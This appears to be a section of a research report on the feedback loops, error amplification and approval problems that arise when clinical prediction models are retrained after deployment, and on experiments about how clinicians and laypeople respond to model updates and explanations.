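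If *x* is a patient's data, *Y* = 1 means the patient died, and ρ₀ is the score fitted before any score was in use, then:

ρ₀(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, no score in use)

ρ₁(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, doctors saw ρ₀(*x*))

The two are equal only if showing the first score made no difference to patients' outcomes. If it did, ρ₁ is too low for patients whom the first score helped. ρ₁ also describes outcomes when doctors saw ρ₀, but since its release they have seen ρ₁ instead. The updated score is therefore wrong for patients without a score and, in general, for patients with the current one.

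Liley and colleagues show that repeated naive updating may make the scores settle where they match the outcomes that follow when doctors act on them, or may make them alternate forever between two values. The hospital with the alert is an example of alternation. Its scores would settle if doctors instead responded gradually, treating 75% of these patients when the score is 30%, 50% when it is 20%, and so on in proportion. A score of 30% would then lead to 15% mortality, so the next version would predict 15%. Doctors would treat fewer patients, and mortality would rise to 22.5%. Later versions would predict 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, approaching 20%.

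At 20%, the score is perfectly accurate, because 20% of patients die with the treatment it prompts. A hospital that checked only the score's accuracy would have no reason to change anything. But 200 patients die each year, and treating everyone would reduce this to 100.

Liley and colleagues also show that fitting a model more closely to data can worsen its actual performance. In the hospital with the alert, a precise method estimates the risk at 10% from the year 2 records and stops the alerts. A cruder method that lowered the estimate only from 30% to 22% would fit the records less closely but would keep the alerts on.

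These results show what can happen, but the size of the effect depends on how much doctors rely on the score. If doctors would treat most of these patients based on the blood results alone, the alert changes few outcomes and the retrained model is only slightly wrong.

### When doctors' corrections disappear

A loop can also form when the records contain doctors' judgements instead of outcomes. Suppose an AI and a doctor each answer yes or no on 1,000 scans. The AI is right on 80% and the doctor, working alone, on 85%. If their errors are independent, the scans divide as follows.

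| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 680 | 170 |
| Doctor wrong | 120 | 30 |

The doctor and the AI agree on 710 of 1,000 scans (71%), including 30 where both are wrong, and disagree on 290. Suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half of the disagreements, without knowing which ones the AI has right. She corrects 60 of her errors but replaces 85 correct answers with wrong ones. Her accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%, while her agreement with the AI rises to 85.5%.

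The feedback also becomes less useful. Working alone, the doctor would have flagged 170 of the AI's 200 errors, but now she flags 85. If the developers treat her final answers as correct, the AI's measured accuracy rises from 71% to 85.5%, even though the software has not changed. The answers they would retrain on now contain 175 errors, 115 of which repeat the AI's. Without the AI's influence, they would have contained 150 errors, only 30 of which matched the AI's.

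Suppose instead that the doctor can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, and adopts its answer in 80% of the cases where it is right and she is wrong, but in only 30% of the cases where she is right and it is wrong. Agreement is almost the same as before, at 85.7%, but her accuracy rises to 89.5%, and she still flags 119 of the AI's errors. A reader who saw only the agreement rate could not tell this doctor from the one who defers at random. Making the AI comprehensible therefore protects the feedback as well as the patient, because a doctor who can predict the AI's errors is more likely to leave corrections in the record.

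Assuming that doctors and software make independent errors is optimistic, because both may well find the same faint or blurred scans difficult. They would then share more errors, and the doctor would have flagged fewer of the software's errors even without seeing its answer.

### Errors over several updates

Adam, Chang and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they also change how common the outcome is in future data. The same team warned in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022) that models must be updated to deal with drift, but that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

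Extending the example of the scans shows how amplification can arise. Assume that each version of the AI ends up 5 percentage points less accurate than the answers it learns from. The first version learned from doctors working alone, who are right 85% of the time, so it reaches 80%. With its influence, the recorded answers are right 82.5% of the time, and the second version reaches 77.5%. The third reaches about 76%, and later versions approach 75%. The gap between the AI and an unaided doctor has doubled from 5 points to 10, although each version learned from its records as well as the last. (This assumes that errors stay independent in every round, which is unlikely once the AI has learned from the doctors' mistakes.)

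*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) concludes from theory and experiments on image classification and language models that retraining can make a model more useful while also amplifying its biases. The bias stays bounded if the model remains well calibrated, meaning that its outputs match the true frequencies. Suppose that 60% of scans with a certain shadow show pneumonia. Software that always gives the likelier answer will label all of them pneumonia, and if half of the next training labels come from the software, the share labelled pneumonia rises to 80%. Software that labels a random 60% of them pneumonia leaves the share unchanged, but a hospital could hardly use software that picked its answers at random.

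### Retraining where hospitals already use models

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, October 2023) reports the largest of these simulations. It used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would have happened if doctors had acted on a model's predictions. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. They measured specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag, with the alert threshold set so that the model still caught 90% of deaths.

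| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model once after use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Developers build a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Doctors use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The likely reason is that the patients doctors saved had the same test results as patients who died, but the records list them as survivors. A model retrained on these records finds it harder to separate the two groups. To keep catching 90% of deaths, it has to flag more patients who would have survived anyway. Doctors would see more false alarms and could reasonably conclude that the new version was worse than the old one.

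The second scenario is harder to notice because the developers of the mortality model may not know that another team's kidney model has changed the records. An intervention that prevents kidney injury can also prevent a death. Vaid, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, calls the result a "model-eat-model world". A doctor trying to understand one model's errors might need to know which other models her hospital has used.

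The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on how doctors behave and how well treatment works, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either in advance. They simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tabular records, so the figures do not apply to image-reading systems or language models.

More recent work has moved from simulated to real use. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) studied the retraining of a model already in clinical practice, and suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce the bias. This would work best where alerts reach only some of the patients with a given pattern. In the hospital with the alert, every patient with the dangerous blood results triggered one in year 2, so removing those patients would leave the developers with no data on that group.

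### How success can look like decay

The same hospital could also damage a working model by monitoring it. In year 2, the model predicts that 30% of the patients with alerts will die, and 10% do. Someone who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model greatly overstates risk.

The model's ability to rank patients also appears to fall. Suppose the hospital has another 9,000 patients whom the model rates as low-risk, 5% of whom die each year. If doctors ignored the model, its AUC would be 0.66. When they act on it and save 200 lives, the AUC falls to 0.54, close to guessing, because the high-risk patients now die only twice as often as the others. An automatic updating program like Levy and colleagues' could lower the predicted risks because of this success.

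Real drift can produce the same figures. If a new drug becomes routine, as dexamethasone did, mortality falls whether or not the model issues an alert, and developers should lower the predicted risk. This is probably what happened to the Southampton score, which may never have guided treatment. Where doctors act on a score, developers can check whether deaths also fell among patients just below the alert threshold. A fall on both sides suggests care has changed generally, while a fall only among patients with alerts suggests the alerts are working.

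pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea* reports a warning that models which predict outcomes well can still create harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose that 90% of a group of patients die without intensive treatment and 60% die with it, and that doctors have been treating half of them. A model trained on their records predicts 75% mortality. If doctors respond by no longer treating the group intensively, 90% die. The retrained model then predicts 90%, which is accurate and matches what doctors see on the ward. Accuracy and agreement with doctors are both high, but neither measure would show that treatment could have saved some of these patients.

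### Slow decline through approved updates

Updates can also make a model worse even when the records are sound and every new version has passed a test. Drug researchers call the equivalent problem in their field *bio-creep*. If each new drug may be slightly worse than the previous one, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether this could happen to medical AI under the US device regulator's 2019 proposal for pre-approved update plans.

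They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one of the two and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. If a model starts at 80% on both, one update could lower sensitivity to 77.5% and raise specificity to 81.25%. The next could raise sensitivity and lower specificity by the same amounts, leaving both at 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they make the model worse on both measures.

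Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules, running each simulation 50 times. In the first setting, a manufacturer proposed updates of this kind at 200 successive time points. In the second, the proposals alternately got better and worse, and in the third, the manufacturer retrained the model as more data arrived. The table gives the final specificity and sensitivity as percentages.

| Approval rule | Declining proposals | Rising and falling proposals | Growing data |
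|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 68.8 / 57.4 |
| Compare with the current version | 71.9 / 71.5 | 80.1 / 80.1 | 95.6 / 95.6 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 74.9 | 95.8 / 95.8 |
| Compare with every approved version and limit errors | 78.1 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 95.4 / 95.2 |

When the proposals were getting worse, comparing each one with the current version lowered both measures by about 7 points. Comparing each one with the first version prevented most of that loss but worked badly in the second setting, because once the model had improved, a much worse version could still pass by matching the original.

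The last rule did reasonably well in all three settings. It requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and it limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. The rule enforces this limit by assigning each test part of the permitted risk of error, which becomes available again once the test has left the window. Improvement is slower under this rule. In the third setting, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% when every update was accepted without testing.

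The guarantee depends on conditions staying fairly constant. In another simulation, the proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at times. The rule approved some of them at those times, and the final model had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that was never updated. Feng and colleagues therefore advise checking that the versions' relative performance is reasonably stable before using the rule. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to design approval rules for populations that change.

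An approval rule also cannot correct for a feedback loop. In the hospital with the alert, the version that gives a 10% risk fits the year 2 records better than the version that gives 30%, so a test on those records would favour the update that stops the alerts. Feng and colleagues note a related problem with a blood test for cancer, where the true outcome may be impossible to measure because the test result affects what patients and doctors do next.

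Their rules also depend only on a model's performance, so they apply equally to readable and opaque models. The researchers mention that a manufacturer might gradually lower performance while trying to make a model simpler or more interpretable. A team that dropped one input a year to help doctors follow a score could lower its performance without noticing. Models could also gradually become harder to understand if each update confused doctors only a little more than the last. Developers who test doctors' understanding should therefore compare the results with those for all earlier versions.

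### Hold-out patients and their cost

A *hold-out set* is a group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's score. These patients can receive the same treatments as anyone else, but the score does not influence their care. Developers retrain the model only on this group's records. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that this may be the only workable way to update many clinical models whose predictions change care.

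If the hospital with the alert withheld the score for 100 of its 1,000 patients, about 30 of them would die and the retrained model would still give a risk of about 30%. With such a small sample, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 21% and 39%, but that whole range is above the alert threshold. After every update, the score would still mean the risk under usual care without the score, so doctors would need to learn its meaning only once.

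About 20 of those 100 patients would die because nobody saw an alert. Naive updating causes 200 extra deaths every other year, or 100 a year on average, so the hold-out set is much better. But a locked model would cause no extra deaths as long as nothing else changed, so a hold-out set is justified only if drift makes updates necessary. Chislett and colleagues likewise present a choice between leaving the model alone, updating it with a hold-out set and updating it without one, each of which has ethical drawbacks.

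The main objection to a hold-out set is that a doctor should use any information that would help her patient. Chislett and colleagues reply that if every doctor does so, the score becomes inaccurate after an update and all patients lose the benefit. This is a good reason for a health service to use a hold-out set, but it doesn't help the patient whose score is missing. In a randomised trial, researchers can tell patients that nobody knows which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues accept that they can't use this defence once a score has proved useful, but they argue that a hold-out set has a different purpose, which is to maintain an existing benefit that would otherwise decay.

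Consent does not easily solve the problem, because volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them could be less accurate for groups who seldom volunteer. Random selection without consent gives better data, but patients may reasonably expect their doctor to have the score, and could lose trust in the health service if they learned it had been withheld. Selecting whole hospitals or districts at random gives everyone in one place the same care, though care then depends on where patients live. It would also help because a doctor who sees scores for most of her patients may apply what she has learned from them to the rest, and her skills may change as she uses the system, so her hold-out patients no longer show what care would be like without the system.

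Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. A family doctor has time to consider many other things, so withholding the score would probably do little immediate harm, and a case can be made for a hold-out set. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates its estimates every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, who could die if an alert is missed. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set there unethical even with consent, because such patients cannot give it freely. Wrong scores also do the most harm in this kind of setting, so accurate model updates are most important there, even though hospitals are least able to use hold-out sets.

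### Recording treatments and first judgements

Hospitals could instead record what doctors did in response to each score. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record the use of models to keep prediction viable. If treatment were an input, the model in the hospital with the alert could in principle learn that patients face a 30% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. A doctor would probably find those two figures more useful than one, because they show the treatment's expected effect.

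Untreated patients for the model to learn from are hard to find. If doctors treat everyone with an alert, the model cannot learn the 30% risk from the new records. If they leave 200 patients untreated because those patients look well, perhaps only 20% of them die, and the model will underestimate the danger to the others. Developers can adjust for this only if the records include whatever made the 200 look well. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system currently records enough for this. They add that nobody can say exactly how much a EuroSCORE II result influenced a surgeon's decision to operate.

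When an AI learns from doctors' judgements, doctors can record their own answers before they see the AI's. In the scan example, the developers would then recover all 170 corrections that the doctor could make alone. They would still need someone to settle the 290 disagreements, since the doctor is wrong in 120 of them, and they would miss the 30 scans where both the doctor and the AI are wrong.

Early answers are much easier to justify ethically than a hold-out set, because the doctor still sees the AI's output before she decides on care. They take time, however, and even a short delay could matter in an emergency. A hospital could limit the burden by asking for them on a random tenth of scans. For every 1,000 scans, that would give about 29 disagreements to review and reveal about 17 of the AI's errors. The sample would also show how often doctors change their answers after seeing the output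 and how often they are right to do so, which final answers alone cannot show. It would not help with the treatment case, where the doctor's judgement may be sound and the outcome has changed.

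## Controlled experiments on how people respond to updated models and explanations

A doctor's corrections are most useful when she can tell which outputs are wrong, and an update can undo what she has learned about spotting errors. Experiments can measure how much of this knowledge people lose and how quickly they rebuild it. The main experiments on updates used laypeople recruited online for short sessions. Clinicians have taken part in related studies of whether explanations help them notice a faulty model.

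### A better assistant and a lower score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who relies on a model for her older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors in that group, and she doesn't know it. To test whether such an update does harm, the researchers built a computer game in which paid online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin advised them and was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Having the answer worked out without Marvin always gave a correct result but earned nothing. The game assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could become an expert on the objects. Players could learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, only from the result they saw after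 each decision.

After 75 objects, some players received an update that made Marvin 85% accurate. For one group, Marvin still failed on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. This group scored lower than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, while compatible updates raised scores. Both the compatible and the incompatible update required players to learn a pattern of three features instead of two, so the harder pattern alone cannot explain the difference.

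The payments help to explain why a more accurate Marvin could do harm. In an extreme case, 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, Marvin fails on exactly those, and the player knows it. She accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. After the update, Marvin fails only on 15 other objects, where she still trusts its answers. She accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. Once she has learned the new pattern, she earns $3.40. Compared with before the update, she loses an average of 3 cents on each object she judges with outdated knowledge and gains only 0.2 cents on each later one. With 75 objects left, she would have to learn the new pattern within the first four to come out ahead. If the penalty for wrong answers were smaller, she would have longer to learn it.

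Scores dropped after the incompatible update and levelled off again within the remaining 75 objects. That is fast, but the players saw the correct result immediately. A doctor who uses a 30-day readmission score has to wait a month for it. If she discharges five patients a day, she will reach 75 in 15 working days but won't know whether the last of them were readmitted until about seven weeks after the update. She would also need more patients if the new errors affected only a small group.

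Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates by training models on 200 records and then on 5,000. In predicting hospital deaths, a logistic regression's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version kept only 40% of the old one's right answers. A small neural network kept 76%. A model trained on 200 records is unusually crude, so hospital updates probably lose fewer right answers than this. Penalizing new errors during training made the updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. The same team writes in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) that where compatibility reduces accuracy too much, developers will need ways to explain to users how the model has changed.

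### The same advice for different reasons

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested how people respond when an update changes a model's reasons but not its advice. The pair recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 361 participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous, a subject the researchers expected them to know little about. For each mushroom, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and the two features that contributed most to it according to SHAP values, and then gave a final answer.

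During the first 15 mushrooms, everyone saw the same three patterns repeatedly. For example, the model classified mushrooms with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills as poisonous. The researchers then announced an update. From then on, all participants received the same advice, but with different reasons. One group saw the two features that the old model would have shown, a second usually saw one of them, and a third usually saw neither.

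The second experiment used loans, because most people have some idea of who repays a debt. In a preliminary survey, 184 people rated income, credit score and loan amount as relevant, and the applicant's state and two dates as irrelevant. The model began with irrelevant reasons for 394 participants, so its new reasons made more sense to them, and with relevant reasons for another 412, so its new reasons made less sense.

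Participants generally noticed when the reasons changed. In the mushroom task and the first loan task, those who saw new reasons reported more change than those who did not, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the second loan task, only participants who had learned how the old model worked clearly noticed. The change did not reliably affect how often participants' final answers matched the advice in any of the three tasks. In the mushroom task, it did not reliably affect their stated trust or satisfaction either.

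For loans, stated trust and satisfaction varied with how well the new reasons matched what people already believed. The table compares participants whose reasons changed almost completely with those whose reasons stayed the same. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | New reasons made more sense | New reasons made less sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, all participants | 0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
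| Stated trust, those who had learned the old model | 0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
| Satisfaction, all participants | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |
| Satisfaction, those who had learned the old model | 0.69 (0.22 to 1.14) | −0.61 (−0.98 to −0.20) |
| Following the advice | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Across all participants, the effects on trust are borderline, since both intervals include zero. They are clearer among people who had learned the old model, defined as correctly answering three questions about its patterns just before the update. Only 330 of the 1,167 participants in the three groups (28%) did so, although all participants had just seen three patterns about five times each. Many users of a new system may therefore have little accurate knowledge for an update to make outdated, at least at first.

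Participants who noticed more change also tended to think the new model was more accurate, although everyone in a task received the same advice. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect any update to be an improvement, and so take a large change in the reasons as a sign of a large improvement.

A developer could therefore raise users' trust by making explanations fit their beliefs, without improving their decisions. Model multiplicity makes this easy, because a team with several equally accurate models can release the one whose reasons users like best. The Stanford team asked six clinicians to choose between two charts of SHAP values, and their preferences could be used in this way. Stated trust is therefore a poor test of whether an update has helped.

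However, participants had good reason to suspect a model that used the month of application to assess a loan, and clinicians used similar knowledge to reject the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. But such knowledge can mislead users when it is out of date. In the summer of 2020, for example, a correctly updated Southampton score might have given inflammation less weight, and a doctor who had spent the spring watching patients with severe inflammation die could easily have thought the new version worse. Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the reasons that have changed and telling users why.

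They also argue that the effects they measured are probably upper limits, because they made the changes unusually obvious. If obvious changes did not affect how often people followed the advice, subtler ones are unlikely to. This is reasonable for a short session, but participants never learned whether the model had been right, and could earn a bonus of at most $1.20. Doctors who had seen a patient harmed might respond more strongly. The measure may also have missed small changes in reliance, because it counted every final answer that matched the model's, even when the participant had already reached that answer alone.

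### When users correct the system

Users who correct a system see its errors more closely than users who only receive its advice. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Donald Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 participants photographs with boxes around human faces. The boxes appeared to come from a system, but the researchers had drawn them by hand. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, whether the system improved, stayed the same or got worse.

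Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to find out why. They analysed responses from 107 participants, who each reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. The system was right 80% of the time in every round. Some participants only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also moved the boxes. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, and told the rest that their answers would go to researchers for quality control.

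The results were weaker than in 2020. Participants who fixed the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly from the others', although the accuracy result was right at the usual cut-off (*p* = 0.050). Honeycutt and colleagues still conclude in their abstract that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy where there was an objectively correct answer, but this conclusion relies largely on the 2020 study. The two studies are also not independent, because two of the four groups in the new analysis are participants from the 2020 study.

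Telling people that the system would learn from them made no significant difference to any measure. But those participants agreed only mildly that the system used their feedback correctly, averaging 4.71 on a seven-point scale, so this was not a strong test.

Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the design with a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change which words the system treated as most important, which is partly a matter of opinion. Giving this feedback did not lower trust or perceived accuracy. Participants also came to think this system was improving, whereas those who looked at faces thought theirs was getting worse, although neither system changed. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after fixing them, and that adjusting a system to one's own view feels different from correcting an obvious mistake.

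Hospitals collect both kinds of feedback. A radiologist who marks a fracture the software missed is correcting an error, while a doctor who rewords a discharge letter is often expressing a preference. If the findings apply to clinicians, the radiologists who supply the most corrections could end up with the lowest opinion of the software. They might then reject some of its correct outputs, and developers who treated every rejection as a software error would train the next version on worse data.

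How users expect their feedback to be used may matter too. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if it was ignored. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) examined whether explanations lead people to believe wrongly that a model will improve over time, and Wang and Yin cite it when they say that novices may expect a model to correct its own errors. A hospital with a locked model can collect corrections for a year before anyone retrains the model. Doctors who see the same mistake the day after they correct it could reasonably think that nobody has read their feedback, unless the hospital tells them when the next version is due.

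### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

An update can introduce a systematic fault that an explanation might in principle reveal. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with practising clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a randomised study in *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases included an AI's predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations as well.

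The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a sound model and explanations than without AI. With a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. On these figures, an AI that was sound for about 72% of patients and biased for the rest would leave clinicians' overall accuracy roughly unchanged. Jabbour called for explanation tools that clinicians can understand better in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

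These clinicians were also using the model for the first time. If they had already used a reliable version for months, they might have noticed a new bias because it differed from what they were used to, or missed it because they had stopped checking.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which explanations added little even when the AI's advice was generally helpful. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons went through the conditions in that order, practice or a second look may explain part of even the first increase.

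Studies that include only correct advice cannot show whether explanations improve doctors' judgment or just make them follow advice more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right, a limit its researchers acknowledge. Suppose doctors who see an explanation follow the advice in 85% of cases instead of 70%, whether or not it is right. They will seem better at diagnosis in a study where all the advice is right, but they will also accept more errors when some of it is wrong.

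Other experiments suggest that explanations can help people reject wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, laypeople working with radiology reports sometimes moved to the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's mistake, even though their first judgement had also been wrong. Bogani and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that people who saw the findings behind a wrong answer were right more often than those who saw only the answer. The difference may be that people can compare a named finding, such as an irregular margin on a lump, with the scan. A heat map shows which areas influenced the model, but a radiologist may be unable to tell from it what the model got wrong.

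When a model is updated, an explanation can also contrast the old and new versions. In the grid game that Solomon and colleagues used in 2025, laypeople recognised far more harmful updates when the demonstration highlighted this contrast. This supports Wang and Yin's advice to show users what has changed, but the game involved no risk to anyone's health.

### A trial with clinicians

None of these experiments let practising clinicians learn how one version of a model behaves before replacing it. A trial could do this with stored X-rays and software that detects fractures, using later scans to confirm which patients had fractures. No patient would be at risk, so the researchers could update the software without telling the clinicians.

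Emergency doctors would read 25 X-rays a week for eight weeks with the first version of the software, and learn the correct diagnoses a week later, as they might in practice. They would then look at new X-rays and predict the software's output and whether it would be right. This test is essential because most of Wang and Yin's participants had not learned the old model. If the doctors had not learned it after 200 cases either, the hospital would first need to make the original version understandable.

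The researchers would next assign the doctors at random to four groups:

- one keeps the old version
- one gets a more accurate version that misses more fractures in children, without notice
- one gets the same version with a notice about children
- one gets an equally accurate version that makes almost no new errors, without notice

Comparing the first two groups' diagnoses would show whether Bansal and colleagues' result holds for doctors, and comparing the second and third groups' would show whether a notice helps. Before the trial, all four groups would have to receive the same statement that the software might change, because warning only some doctors would make them more alert than the rest.

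New errors are rare, which complicates the design. If an update turns 3% of answers from right to wrong, a doctor who reads 100 X-rays will see about three new errors. Researchers can add more of these cases, but only in separate tests and without telling the doctors the correct diagnoses. Otherwise, the doctors would conclude that the software was worse than it is.

The researchers would judge the notice mainly by how often doctors accept a new error. Suppose doctors accept 60% of these errors without a notice and 45% with one, and each doctor sees ten such cases in the tests. If the correlation between one doctor's answers is 0.2, the trial would need about 48 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would need 192 doctors in all, fewer than half as many as Jabbour and colleagues recruited, although eight weeks of reading is much more work than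 nine written cases. The researchers would also have to count how often doctors reject correct outputs, because a notice could reduce accepted errors simply by making doctors distrust every output.

Half the doctors in each group could mark the location of missed fractures during the first eight weeks, while the others only read the images. Asking all the doctors to estimate the software's accuracy would then show whether making corrections lowers their opinion of it, as it seemed to do with laypeople in 2020. The researchers should record how much the doctors say they trust the software, but not treat a rise in that trust as success.

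In ten cases, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* secretly replaced the explanations for an AI's insulin doses with faulty ones, made by shuffling features and their contributions. The fracture trial could include a similar check by showing a few X-rays with heat maps that belong to other images. If doctors agreed with the software just as often in those cases, they would probably not be using the heat maps to judge its answers.

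Repeating the tests one, four, eight and twelve weeks after the update would show how long doctors take to recover. Bansal and colleagues' game, with 75 objects, was too short to measure this. If recovery took eight weeks and a hospital released a new version every three months, its doctors would have an outdated understanding of the software for more than half the year.

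## Interviews, surveys and field studies of what clinicians need and report

Before researchers compare explanations in an experiment, someone has to find out what clinicians want to know. Developers can ask clinicians, or show them real outputs and watch what they do. Asking is quicker, but it works only if clinicians can say in advance what would help them.

### An explanation built from clinicians' questions

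Cerebral palsy is a lifelong movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Treatment helps most if it starts early, but specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is between one and two years old. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows a Norwegian team whose software estimates the risk from a three-minute video of a younger infant. Researchers had developed the model with 557 such videos, collected over 17 years.

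The 18-month study began once the model was finished. Five developers and three clinicians took part, and the team tested the software on nine infants. The researchers interviewed the developers, sat in on ten of their meetings and spent 73 hours observing in the clinic. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. The team then showed them only the predicted risk, hoping that the lack of an explanation would prompt questions. For the first infant, the software gave a risk of 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and they had little to say about it.

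The second infant also got 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried and had planned another examination in three months. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" The developers concluded that she wanted to compare its assessment with her own and had no particular interest in how it worked.

The developers spent three days watching how three clinicians reached decisions. When the clinicians disagreed about a video, the one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed a ten-second stretch and pointed at the screen. After the third viewing, the other two agreed with her, although nobody had described the signs in words. The developers decided to let clinicians examine the software's predictions in the same way, so they added a graph that shows a separate risk for each five-second window of the video.

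The graph was ready for the third infant. The clinicians were confident that the child did not have cerebral palsy, and Hanne wondered why the software gave a risk of 8% rather than 0% or 1%. The graph showed a higher risk near the end, so they replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little by itself.

The next four infants and the ninth caused no serious disagreement. For the eighth, the software gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a standard movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

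### What changing the display achieved

All the changes in the study were to the software around the model. The developers had expected to need SHAP values or heat maps, but the clinicians were satisfied with a more detailed version of the output. Clinical feedback can therefore make a system easier to examine without changing the model.

Nine infants are far too few to retrain a model on, but the screen could be redesigned in response to one good question. Adding the graph also could not make correct predictions wrong, as retraining often does.

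The graph shows which seconds raised the risk but not why, so the clinician has to work out the reason. The clinicians noticed a clenched fist, but the model might have responded to something else in the same seconds, such as camera movement. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians believe the system reasons as they do and trust it too much. When the system disagrees with them, they may also assume the mistake is theirs, as Hanne briefly did.

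The developers could test how serious this problem is by occasionally showing clinicians a graph with its windows in the wrong order, like the faulty explanations in the insulin study, and checking whether they still find a convincing sign in the marked seconds.

The study did not measure comprehensibility directly, because nobody asked the clinicians to predict the software's outputs or errors. The sample was also small. About one in ten infants in this screening programme has cerebral palsy, so nine infants would include about one case on average. The paper does not report whether the eighth infant was later diagnosed, so it is unclear who was right in the only serious disagreement. Two of the four authors were also informants, and one of them could profit from the software, as could the hospital and the university. The other two collected and analysed the data to limit this conflict of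 interest.

If the developers later retrain the model, they could plot the old and new versions' lines on one graph as a simple bi-factual explanation.

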